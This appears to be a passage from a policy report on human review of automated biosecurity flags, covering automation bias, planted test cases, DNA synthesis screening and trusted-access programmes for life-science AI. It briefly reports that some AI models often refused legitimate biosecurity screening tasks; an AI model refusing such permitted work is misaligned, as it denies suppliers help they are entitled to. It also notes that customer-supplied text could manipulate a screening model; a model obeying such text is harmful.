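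Reviewers of biological flags may not drift in this direction. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without such feedback and instead stretched the category to include milder examples as real ones became rare. A flag reviewer sorts texts one at a time and almost never learns whether she was right, so she might gradually come to see ordinary virology as suspicious. Most of the search experiments also had targets in 2–5% of trials, and dangerous cases make up a smaller share of a queue of biological flags.

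Fear of blame, like the stretched category, can lead reviewers to escalate too much. If a reviewer's manager will hear about a wrong clearance but never about a wrong block, escalating everything is the safest choice for her, even when it is bad for the organisation. Caruso and colleagues mention a laboratory mammography task in which Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the feedback about missed cancers, and participants became too ready to report cancer. A manager who circulates every missed case but no wrong blocks may have the same effect on a review team.

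Research on automated aids separates compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means trusting the aid when it raises no alarm. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found false alarms and misses affect the two differently. A biosafety officer who ignores most flags may therefore still assume that an unflagged proposal is safe, so an organisation needs to test how reviewers handle both flagged and unflagged proposals.

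### Judging before seeing the score

An obvious remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the classifier's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, in which 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and contradicted the witnesses in the third.

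In that last case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the software's rating made the right initial judgement, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first.

The protection didn't last. When the people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the equivalent step. The difference was not statistically significant. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 adopted the software's answer, but another 32 settled on "medium", which was also wrong. A reviewer who disagrees with a classifier could do something similar by marking the case as unclear and passing it on.

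A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases gave a similar result. The witness statements clearly supported one verdict, yet only about 30% of each group gave the right answer in all three cases where the software was wrong. Agudo and colleagues also cite more encouraging work by Green and Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested. They were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the software's assessment.

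The organisation should keep the reviewer's first judgement, because it loses the benefit of an independent view if the reviewer can overwrite that judgement after seeing the classifier's score. Agudo and colleagues propose that people judge first, software gives a second opinion, and a third party settles disagreements. In an escalation path, the organisation would record the reviewer's answer before revealing the score, then send any disagreement to a specialist who sees both answers without knowing which came from the software.

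Judging first can lead people to make more errors when the software is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of the people who saw its correct ratings beforehand got both of the other cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. The second experiment found no such significant difference, so the effect may be small.

Reviewers know the classifier flagged a case because it is in their queue, so hiding the score doesn't hide the verdict. The organisation can also hide the category and any highlighted passages, which may be wrong anyway, as they often were in the test of Llama Guard 4. To hide the verdict, it has to mix in unflagged cases. Making half the queue unflagged would double the work, so a team might do this for one day a month and compare the results with those from an ordinary day. A committee that reviews every proposal can avoid this problem more easily, because members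 can read a proposal before anyone tells them whether the classifier flagged it.

### Planting cases with known answers

Airports already test screeners with planted cases. Threat Image Projection software adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take more training.

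Planted cases may also help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among many Ls. A T was present in 10% of ordinary trials. When 50 extra trials with a T were scattered among 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare.

In a later experiment, 81 students looked for either of two letters, one of which made up 80% of the planted targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. If the same holds for biology, a test set full of toxin questions would make reviewers better at spotting toxins but do little for virology. However, searching for letters on a screen is very different from reviewing a grant proposal, and Becker and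 colleagues leave open whether mixed examples from one broad category would help with the whole category.

The improvement seems to come from making targets feel less rare, which takes many planted cases. Becker and colleagues' first experiment raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in the invented chatbot's review queue, the organisation would have to add about 325 dangerous cases a week to the existing 1,009 and employ three more full-time reviewers. That may be too expensive for an uncertain benefit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments raised detection but also caused more false alarms.

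Planted cases are still worth having as a measurement, and this takes far fewer of them. To estimate a miss rate *m* to within a margin *w* with 95% confidence, a team needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *m*(1 − *m*) / *w*²

planted dangerous cases. For a rate near 20% and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 62. If reviewers dismissed 12 of the 62, the true rate would probably be between 11% and 31%. Other questions need different numbers:

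| What the team wants to know | Planted dangerous cases |
|---|---|
| Whether the miss rate is below 10%, if reviewers miss none | 29 |
| A miss rate near 20%, to within 10 points | 62 |
| A miss rate near 20%, to within 5 points | 246 |
| Whether a new procedure cut misses from 20% to 10% (80% chance of detecting it) | 199 before and 199 after |

The 62 cases give one miss rate for the whole team. To measure each of the nine reviewers as precisely, the organisation needs 558 judgements, which can come from giving all nine the same 62 cases, as long as they don't discuss them. Over a quarter, that is 43 judgements a week, which adds about 4% to the queue and takes 11 hours of reviewers' time. Five cases per reviewer each quarter would be too few, because a reviewer who caught all five could still have a miss rate of 45%.

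The planted cases must be independent, as in any test of the classifier itself. They should also arrive through the normal queue with a plausible account history, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the cases so that any resulting ban or report to the police can be stopped before it takes effect. The biological content needs the same protection as real dangerous requests, and a case can often test a reviewer's judgement without the most sensitive details.

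A team should also plant harmless cases, which OpenAI's two-day test of its review queue did not include. These cases matter most at the later steps, where reviewers expect the people before them to have been right.

### Second reviewers, training and working conditions

Experiments on having two people review a case have been discouraging. Skitka found that 48 pairs made no fewer errors of either kind on the flight task than 48 students working alone. Wolfe and colleagues found that having two people search together didn't solve the low-prevalence problem either. Becker and colleagues list conflicting results for double reading.

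But Skitka's pairs shared a screen, and the second member had to solve arithmetic problems at the same time. Two reviewers who can't see each other's answers might do better. If each independently misses 20% of dangerous cases and either can escalate, together they will miss only 4%. But they will also escalate almost twice as many legitimate cases, and the first step will take twice as many hours. A review team can get much of the information with less work by giving a second person a random 100 cases a week. With the error rates assumed here, the two reviewers should disagree on about ten. If they never disagree, they are probably both following the same cue.

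The earlier estimate of one find in 38 years suggests that reviewing unflagged traffic is a weak way to find dangerous requests. Concentrating on flags that the second automated check released helps, but not enough. In the staffing example, a team that read 1,000 of them a week would double its workload and find a dangerous one about every two years. A smaller sample is useful mainly because it makes people judge cases without relying on a flag. It may also reveal a gap in a rule, which matters more than a single missed case.

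Skitka also compared three ways of briefing students. Those told that they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones, and those told that they must check followed 3.31. Students who were also taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. None of the briefings reduced errors of omission. Adding the word "Verify" to every message on the screen made no difference, so asking reviewers to tick a box confirming that they have checked a case is unlikely to help much.

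Training in biology helps a reviewer recognise that a proposed method wouldn't work, or that an alarming word is routine in vaccine research. The mammography results suggest that it also offers some protection against wrong advice. But professionals were no less prone than novices to the low-prevalence effect, so virologists need planted cases as much as other reviewers do.

The evidence for rotating reviewers is only indirect. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) finds that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors at the end of a shift and when the system has usually been reliable. It seems sensible to give reviewers uninterrupted time to review flags and to move them to other work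 before they tire. The organisation can check whether this helps by comparing how well reviewers do on planted cases early and late in a shift.

Making people accountable has mixed results. *Check the box!* cites a flight simulation in which responsibility for accuracy reduced automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on airline pilots, but pilots who felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That doesn't prove the feeling caused the checking, because careful pilots may be more inclined to feel responsible.

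The same pilots tended to "remember" evidence that had never been there when they explained their decisions. A reviewer who confirms a flag and then writes a justification may likewise sincerely describe a suspicious message that doesn't exist. It is safer to have her mark the relevant passages while she reads and write her reasons before she sees the score. An auditor can then compare her reasons with the text.

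Rewards can shift attention too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the reward for them was higher than for common ones, although rarity had a stronger influence than reward. A company that pays or promotes reviewers by the number of cases they close rewards speed. Agudo and colleagues argue that people who oversee software need the time, skills and incentives to disagree with it. At a minimum, disagreeing with the classifier shouldn't require more forms, approvals or explanation than agreeing with it.

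### Signs that review exists only on paper

Reviewers who nearly always agree with the software may not be reviewing at all. Agudo and colleagues discuss RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners in Catalonia on their risk of reoffending. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the people it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. The officials may still have been careful, since an 18% risk may deserve a "high" rating and the 3.2% covers all ratings, including the low ones. But an official who wants to change a rating needs a colleague to validate the change, so agreeing is easier.

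For biological flags, near-total agreement with the classifier is a clearer warning, since first reviewers in the staffing example should clear about 94% of their cases. But near-total disagreement doesn't prove that a review was careful. A reviewer who cleared every case without reading it would be right 99.2% of the time, while the careful reviewer assumed earlier would be right 94.9% of the time, so ranking staff by accuracy would favor the careless one. Managers could distinguish the two only by their results on the planted dangerous cases.

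Short review times are stronger evidence that a reviewer isn't reading the cases. Someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through about 80 words in 20 seconds, too few to cover a conversation and an account history. Some cases are easy enough to decide that quickly, so an auditor should look at how the times vary. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on both a homework question and a long exchange about an unfamiliar toxin, they are probably closing cases without reading them properly. Logs of which pages a reviewer opened before deciding are even better evidence.

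A lack of reversals is another warning sign. In a working system, some appeals succeed, specialists sometimes overrule first reviewers, and rechecking a sample of decisions finds mistakes. If an organisation can't show one flag that a person overturned last quarter, either nobody has the authority to overturn flags or nobody is using it. Repeated wording in the written reasons suggests the same problem.

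These statistics need hundreds of cases, and a university committee may review only 40 proposals a year. If its classifier flagged four and the committee agreed each time, nobody can tell from that alone whether the members thought about the flags. An auditor would do better to read the minutes for concerns the classifier didn't raise or flags that somebody argued against.

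## Reviewing flagged DNA orders

DNA suppliers have paired automated flags with human reviewers since the early 2000s, so they have far more experience with this than AI companies do. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American supplier Blue Heron Biotech tested a program that compared orders with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins, and a person followed up on the matches (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

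In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing human review with software that would check each order against a prepared list of worrying sequences. This would be faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already had better methods, and the two companies withdrew the plan within months. That November they and three other firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol required a human expert to review every possible match to a pathogen or toxin. IGSC members now screen an estimated 80% of the world's synthetic DNA, according to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026).

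### From order to shipment

Suppose a vaccine laboratory orders a gene from a regulated virus. The supplier will already have checked the laboratory once, when the laboratory opened its account. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes a form for this check from IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit where two of the paper's three authors work. The customer gives a name, email address, phone number, delivery address, institution and website. The supplier looks for the name on government watchlists, checks that the email address belongs to the institution, and finds the delivery address on a map.

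When an order arrives, software compares the sequence with databases of known genes. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes the "best match" method that the US government recommended in 2010. The software looks for the closest known match to each stretch of 200 base pairs (the letters of DNA) and to the six protein sequences it could encode. If that match is unique to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order.

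An expert then examines the match. Under the first IGSC protocol, the expert could accept the order, accept it after further checks on the customer, or reject it. The vaccine laboratory's match is real, so the supplier also has to find out whether the laboratory should have this gene.

The supplier asks who will use the DNA and for what, and requests evidence such as publications, a grant award, a government licence or a biosafety officer's signature. The US government's companion guide for suppliers lists warning signs, including unusual payment or shipping arrangements and a proposed use that doesn't fit the customer's job. If the answers don't resolve the concern, the guidance tells the supplier to contact the nearest FBI field office, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. Epstein and colleagues point out that suppliers can find this step difficult because they also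 need to keep their customers' trust and protect their intellectual property.

A customer may have no way to challenge a refused order. Commenters on the draft of the 2010 guidance asked for an appeal process, but the government declined to add one because companies already reserve the right to refuse orders for many reasons.

Finally, the supplier keeps a record. The 2010 guidance recommended keeping it for eight years, to match the time limit for prosecuting illegal possession of a biological agent. The 2023 version recommends three years, or eight if possible, while the IGSC still requires eight. The *SynNA Companion Guide* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, also advises suppliers to test their screening periodically, with outside help if necessary.

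The time available for review varies with the length of the DNA ordered. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) reports that customers in many parts of the world can receive short pieces of DNA within 24 hours, whereas gene-length pieces take about a week. A reviewer can often examine a gene-length order without delaying it, but even a quick review may delay a next-day order.

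### Why a match needs interpretation

Dangerous organisms have harmless relatives. Vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine, is so similar to the smallpox virus that a 2004 US law against making the smallpox virus arguably covered the vaccine too. Regulated bacteria also have ordinary metabolic genes that don't make anyone ill. Biologists use some pieces of human viruses and regulated organisms as everyday laboratory tools. Baum and colleagues found such tools in 0.45% of the sequences they screened.

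Even DNA ordered to help detect a dangerous virus can look dangerous. In June 2025 NIST ordered three DNA constructs containing the regions that diagnostic tests use to recognise mpox, smallpox and related viruses. The supplier flagged the smallpox sequence and required NIST to complete follow-up checks. NIST then placed the same order with other suppliers and found that their processes differed. One reason is that government guidance leaves most technical choices open, as *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains, and many companies have built their own systems. Tests have also found gaps in screening across the industry.

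Short fragments are harder to judge because a stretch of 50 letters is more likely than one of 200 to resemble both a pathogen and something harmless. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) warned that alerts on single short sequences can produce many false positives. US guidance nevertheless reduced its screening length from 200 to 50 letters in 2023, because people can join short pieces together. Reviewers can expect more ambiguous matches as a result.

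Some sequences have no known relative. Biologists can now design proteins with software, and comparing a new protein with known genes reveals little about what it does. Baum and colleagues note that refusing every unfamiliar sequence would stop a great deal of legitimate research. In *Beyond Sequence Similarity*, Able, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) propose screening by predicted function rather than by similarity. They acknowledge that the field still needs standard definitions of dangerous functions, ways to evaluate the predictions, and more laboratory data on which functions are hazardous.

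Reviewers therefore need to know a lot of biology, and expertise in one organism may not help with the next. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering had to assess flagged sequences from a citrus pathogen, a malaria parasite and a strain of *E. coli*, among others.

Reviewers also need to know about customers, and much of this knowledge is local. A personal email address looks suspicious when the customer works at a European university, but suppliers told Carter and colleagues that legitimate researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use one. Some highly reputable laboratories have no formal process for approving projects, so they can't supply a biosafety officer's signature. Many customers write only "research purposes" when asked what they will use a sequence for.

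Reviewers can learn some of this from experience with cases. IBBIS has written a game with a dozen invented customers, and suppliers have used it to train customer service staff.

### What expert review costs

The best recent cost figures come from Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. They timed people checking customers and quote a 2025 analysis for the UK that two of them helped write. The flag rates in the table come from SecureDNA, the screening system that Baum and colleagues developed, and other systems may flag more or fewer sequences.

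| Quantity | Figure | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences matching a controlled organism or a human virus | 0.85% | 2026 |
| Sequences that SecureDNA would recommend refusing | 0.27% | 2026 |
| Sequence screening, per gene-length order | £0.10 | 2025 |
| Customer screening, per gene-length order | £0.95 | 2025 |
| Sequence screening, per flagged order | £0.53 | 2025 |
| Customer screening, per flagged order | £73 | 2025 |
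| First round of manual customer checks | 15.6 minutes, $14.04 | 2026 |

If the two customer-screening costs describe the same set of orders, at most about 1.3% of orders can be flagged, because flagging more at £73 each would push the average cost above £0.95.

The £73 and the $14.04 cover different amounts of work. Acelas and colleagues stopped timing when the screener decided to ship, refuse or ask for more information, so their figure excludes any correspondence with the customer. They also assumed a wage of $54 an hour, based on customer service salaries at a large supplier. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) says reviewing flagged or ambiguous sequences generally requires highly skilled labour, which probably costs more.

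Screening can't cost less than the expert labour needed to review flagged orders. Software can compare another thousand orders for almost nothing, but every flag takes up an expert's time. The price of DNA synthesis has fallen more than a thousandfold since 2002, and experts' wages have not, so review makes up a growing share of what an order costs. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* reports that when the US government asked for comments on its guidance, many respondents called manual review of false positives the greatest cost of screening. Careful suppliers bear this cost, which careless competitors avoid.

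Even so, a supplier can have a person review every flag, which would be impractical for the hypothetical chatbot's 100,000 flags a week. If the supplier screens 10,000 sequences a week and 0.85% of them match, it has 85 cases. At 15.6 minutes each, the first round of checks takes about 22 hours.

### Letting AI check the customer

Much of a reviewer's time goes on looking things up. Acelas and colleagues tested whether language models could take over that part, using five tasks:

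- confirm that the customer works at the institution they name
- confirm that the institution does life-science research
- confirm that the email domain belongs to the institution
- look for the customer and the institution on sanctions and export-control lists
- find earlier work by the customer or the institution that relates to the order

The team built 41 customer profiles from real researchers and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Twenty-seven were academics or company scientists who had worked with such sequences, or whose company had. Seven came from institutions on a US sanctions list, and seven were life scientists with no record of relevant work. Five models each did the tasks twice, once with web search alone and once with access to publication databases and the US list as well. Two of the paper's authors were the human screeners, and each covered 20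 or 21 profiles.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro with added tools | Human screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate over all measures | 89.8% | 79.7% |
| Correct choice to flag or not | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Time per customer | 2.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| Cost per customer | $1.18 | $14.04 |

The AI's time and cost include a person who read its report and made the final decision.

Summaries of the study, such as *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), quote the first row, about 90% against 80%. That average includes whether the screener cited independent sources, whether the sources supported the claims, and how relevant the earlier work was, all of which matter to someone who has to check the report. But in deciding whether to flag, the AI's lead was only about two checks out of 164, and with 41 profiles the test could not reliably detect differences smaller than roughly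 10 to 14 percentage points.

The comparison also favoured the AI in several ways. The researchers had refined the models' instructions over many rounds, while the two human screeners got an earlier version and no training for the task. Both knew the field well, but neither was a professional screener. A different Gemini model graded everything except the flags, and it may have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. One author works for Aclid, which sells screening software to DNA suppliers. The paper discloses nearly all of this, and the researchers expect that trained screeners would do better than the human baseline.

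None of it undermines the narrower finding that AI can collect this information quickly and cheaply. But the study didn't test whether AI should also decide who gets the DNA; it measured only the five information tasks. A person made every decision to ship, refuse or ask for more information, and nobody graded those decisions.

The main test also didn't include customers who were lying. In a small extra test with one invented customer, all ten AI set-ups noticed most of the warning signs, but eight accepted a fake company that resembled a real one. The team also warns that text supplied by a customer could manipulate the model. A supplier that wanted to automate the decision would need to know how often deceptive customers get through, which can't be estimated from one invented customer.

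The error rate is too high for automatic decisions. If each of the four checks that can raise a flag is right 90.2% of the time and the errors are independent, about a third of customers will have at least one wrong result. A reviewer may see that a wrong result doesn't matter, or ask the customer about it. An automatic rule that refused anyone with a flag would wrongly refuse many of these customers.

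The errors would also affect some customers more than others. The models missed 15% of the flags they should have raised about Chinese customers' email domains, compared with under 5% elsewhere, though the 15% may instead be a share of all checks on those domains. Usually the researcher was reputable but used a personal address. Customers with few publications or a little-known institution may instead be flagged unnecessarily, because neither an AI nor a person can find much about them. The 41 profiles underrepresent these customers, since the team found everyone profiled through public records.

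Besides, automating the decision would save very little. Of the $1.18, the AI's work cost $0.10 and the person's cost $1.08. That $1.08 pays for about 72 seconds, which is not long to read a report and decide whether to ship a sequence of concern, and a hurried reviewer is prone to automation bias. A supplier could use some of its savings to give the reviewer five minutes, which would raise the total to $4.60, still only a third of the cost of manual screening.

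Acelas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They recommend pilots in which AI gathers information while people control customer communication and decide whether to ship. They also want future standards to specify acceptable rates for both kinds of error.

The team also had to exclude several models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused the screening tasks on biosecurity grounds. When an AI company wrongly blocks this work, it can make a DNA supplier's safeguards more expensive.

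### Flags precise enough to act on alone

SecureDNA tries to reduce the cost of review in a different way, by making its flags so precise that nobody has to interpret them. It looks for exact matches to short stretches that occur only in controlled sequences or in variants predicted to work the same way, rather than for the order's closest relative. Its developers remove every stretch that also appears in a known harmless sequence. Encryption hides the customer's order from the database and the database's contents from the customer, and the result comes back faster than most web pages load.

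Baum and colleagues ran their screening method on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that suppliers in the US, Europe and China had made. It would have recommended refusing 0.27% of them. Thirty sequences, about one in 5,000, were false alarms, all from viruses or mutants missing from the public database that the developers had used to identify harmless DNA. Baum and colleagues conclude that this precision removes the need for expert review. In the preprint of the same title, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) had written only that the method "may not require" experts to check its results.

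This sample is much larger than those in the AI tests discussed earlier, and large enough to support a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. But the developers ran the test themselves. The preprint reported a refusal rate of 0.41% on what appears to be the same collection of orders, so the developers may have improved the database after studying those results. Testing on a new set of orders would show whether the lower rate holds.

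The evidence about misses is weaker. The system missed none of the controlled sequences in the collection, but there were only about 400, so the true miss rate could be as high as 0.75% even if all the sequences were independent. The preprint mentions customers who ordered many variants of one gene, so they weren't all independent.

SecureDNA's false alarms, like Anthropic's false positives, don't include every wrong block. Baum and colleagues count only cases in which the software misidentifies the DNA, so they leave out cases such as a vaccine laboratory being refused a regulated gene it needs. At current volumes, they expect about 50 legitimate requests a day worldwide for controlled sequences, plus four refusals a day caused by mistaken matches. That makes about 20,000 refusals a year. If one of those orders came from an attacker, the chance that any given refusal stopped that attacker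 would be 0.005%, lower than the 0.0095% for the chatbot's flags.

By the formula given earlier, refusing all 20,000 is still better than allowing them all if a wrong clearance does more than about 20,000 times as much harm as a wrong block, which may well be true for a virus that could cause a pandemic. But the supplier can do better by finding out who the customer is, which requires evidence beyond the DNA itself.

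SecureDNA gets this evidence from the customer's institution. A biosafety officer can sign an electronic exemption for the sequences a laboratory has permission to use. When a member of the laboratory orders one of these sequences, the system allows the order and notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. The developers describe their system as fully automated, which is true for individual orders, but a person still makes one judgement covering many orders before any of them arrives.

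The preprint calls the software's verdict "final for benchtops and advisory for centralized providers". A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* explains that the usual workflow doesn't fit these machines because the customer buys the machine, and often special chemicals, from a manufacturer. No supplier can hold a shipment of DNA while an expert reviews the order, so the machine has to decide by itself. It can refuse to make a flagged sequence until someone produces an exemption, but it would be nearly unusable if the software produced many ambiguous flags.

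People can still decide who gets a benchtop DNA synthesizer. NTI's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* recommends that manufacturers rigorously screen anyone who wants to buy or use one. The 2023 US guidance also asks manufacturers to sell only to verified customers when a machine can make sequences of concern, and to track legitimate use after the sale.

The case for removing the reviewer is weaker for central suppliers, which already have staff who talk to customers and a few days to do so. They could use SecureDNA's precision to reduce flags and spend the time saved on the customers whose orders are still flagged. SecureDNA's developers also expect advances in protein design to make the screening gradually less effective. A supplier that had dismissed its experts would then have nobody to judge unfamiliar orders.

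### What the rules require

Government and industry rules mostly make the supplier responsible for following up on flagged orders. The rules differ in how binding they are and in how much the customer is expected to do.

| Rule | Status | Follow-up on a sequence of concern |
|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol (2009, revised 2024) | Applies to member companies | A human expert reviews the match, and the supplier verifies the customer and the intended use |
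| US health department guidance (2010, revised 2023) | Voluntary | The supplier verifies the customer and the use, and can consult the FBI |
| US federal framework (2024) | Condition of federal research funding, under revision from May 2025 | The supplier verifies the customer and reports suspicious orders |
| US policy of November 2026 | Phasing in for federally funded research | Approved suppliers verify customers and screen orders |
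| UK guidance (2024) | Guidance | The supplier verifies the customer and the use, and asks for proof of legal authorisation where needed |
| EU Biotech Act (proposed December 2025) | Draft in July 2026 | The supplier assesses whether the customer has a legitimate need |
| US Senate bill S.3741 (January 2026) | Bill | The Commerce Department would require suppliers to screen orders and customers |

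The IGSC protocol is the most explicit about human reviewers. Its latest version also suggests that the supplier have enough expertise to understand the customer's research. The government texts focus on what the supplier should verify, and the 2024 US framework encouraged automated tools for checking identity, according to Carter and colleagues. A supplier that wants to automate more of the follow-up should check whether each rule calls for a human reviewer or only for a result.

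The US rules have changed repeatedly. The 2024 framework would have made federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that declared their own compliance. Its first stage was due on 26 April 2025 and covered sequences of at least 200 letters. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a second stage, due on 13 October 2026, that would have lowered the minimum to 50. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. A year later they had published nothing, according to *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid*. They released the new policy in November 2026, about 15 months after the deadline.

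The May 2025 order had also aimed to extend screening to research without federal funding, an estimated 25% of US work on human pathogens, but the November policy doesn't cover that research. Senator Tom Cotton's bill, S.3741, would apply to suppliers whoever their customers are. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) lists the bill's main provisions, which include a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools. None of those provisions mentions a human reviewer, so the Commerce Department might have to decide whether to require one when it writes the rules. NTI says the text Congress needs to close the gap already exists.

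The UK guidance gives customers more responsibilities. They should tell the supplier when an order contains a sequence of concern and send evidence of legitimate use with it, as the US guidance also recommends. They must assess the risk of any sequence that could count as a harmful substance under UK law. The supplier asks customers to update their details every 18 months, and both sides keep records for at least three years.

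The EU proposal would go further than any of the guidance by making screening a legal duty for suppliers across the Union. It compares assessing a customer's need to banks' "know your customer" checks. Acelas and colleagues think their version of AI screening would fit this approach, since a person still decides whether to ship.

Suppliers elsewhere may also have to follow such rules to sell in these markets. Hopkins expects US requirements to spread screening abroad this way, without a treaty. Foreign suppliers would then need reviewers who can judge an unfamiliar sequence and an unfamiliar laboratory. Commenters told the US government in 2020 that a lack of such experts was already holding screening back.

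## Verifying users and moving review to their institutions

DNA suppliers check customers when they open an account, so reviewers know something about the laboratory before its first order arrives. AI companies have begun to do the same for biologists. Under this approach, called trusted access, the company vets a user once and then loosens the safeguards for that user, so the classifier doesn't have to infer from each question whether the user is, for example, a vaccine developer.

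Trusted access can save a working virologist a lot of trouble, because she goes through a single application instead of having her questions repeatedly blocked. If she asks 50 questions a week, or about 2,500 a year, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly block about 25 a year, and one whose rules cover all of virology would block nearly all of them.

A wrong vetting decision can do more damage than a wrong classifier decision. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 dangerous questions. A classifier that catches 95% of such questions lets one through on average. A vetting process that wrongly admits 5% of attackers also gives away one answer per attacker on average, but 19 attackers in 20 get nothing and the other gets all 20 answers. If the plan needs every answer, only the vetting error helps the attacker. This comparison makes the classifier look better than it is, because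 its misses cluster by topic and the attacker's topic may be one it tends to miss. Even so, the comparison is a reason to keep some safeguards for vetted users and to continue monitoring them.

### What an application involves

By May 2025, Anthropic was letting some users access models without the usual output classifiers. Its staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information.

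Two OpenAI forms show what vetting users can cover. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for the company's general-purpose models, and *Request access* is for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-science research.

The person who submits the application has to show who she is, that she belongs to the company, and that she has authority to apply on its behalf. For GPT-Rosalind, she also goes through a government ID check.

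A company applying to OpenAI must describe research that fits the company's own mission. If OpenAI approves the application, the company may use the general-purpose models' looser settings only for that research. OpenAI's examples of acceptable work include vaccines, diagnostics, quality assurance and supervised teaching. The work must also be "institutionally authorized", so the company's biosafety committee can do part of the vetting by approving it. The company could include the approval's number, scope and expiry date in its application, and OpenAI could ask for a current approval when that one expires.

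The security measures OpenAI wants include a channel for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who oversees the programme. Under GPT-Rosalind's criteria, the organisation should also limit access to people with a defined need and revoke it promptly. OpenAI can check a passport without much difficulty, but it can't easily tell from outside whether a company's misconduct channel works, and for that the form relies on the applicant's own declaration.

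After approval, the company must tell OpenAI when anything in its application changes and report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can ask for more documents throughout the access period. It can also, at its sole discretion, add conditions or suspend access without a refund.

Approvals should also have a fixed end date. Researchers change laboratories and projects move from one virus to another, so an old approval may cover work that nobody vetted.

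### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes

In late August 2026 Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a life-science programme it was setting up with the US government. The same day, it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. To qualify, a laboratory's principal investigator (the scientist in charge) had to be verified. This verification did not unlock biology on the Fable models, so Anthropic evidently requires more for that access than proof that someone is a real scientist.

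Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* named the programme the Life Sciences Verification Program a few days later. Participants could use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards meant for professional research and development, while all its other safeguards stayed on. Anthropic then offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, and R&D World described the programme as invitation-only. By November, life scientists could apply for access to the newer Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

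OpenAI began with selected institutions that already had contracts with it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. OpenAI then released GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 as a preview for selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In May it launched Rosalind Biodefense, a program that pays for trusted developers to use the model on defences against biological threats. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reports that OpenAI also offered federal agencies early access.

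GPT-Rosalind now has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday work such as reading the literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes a newer model. Discovery customers must go through another review to get the Research tier. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. That makes sense if the extra review keeps out most of the dangerous applicants, but it means the people with the most capable model are monitored less strictly.

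| | Life Sciences Verification Program | Trusted Access for Biology Research | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
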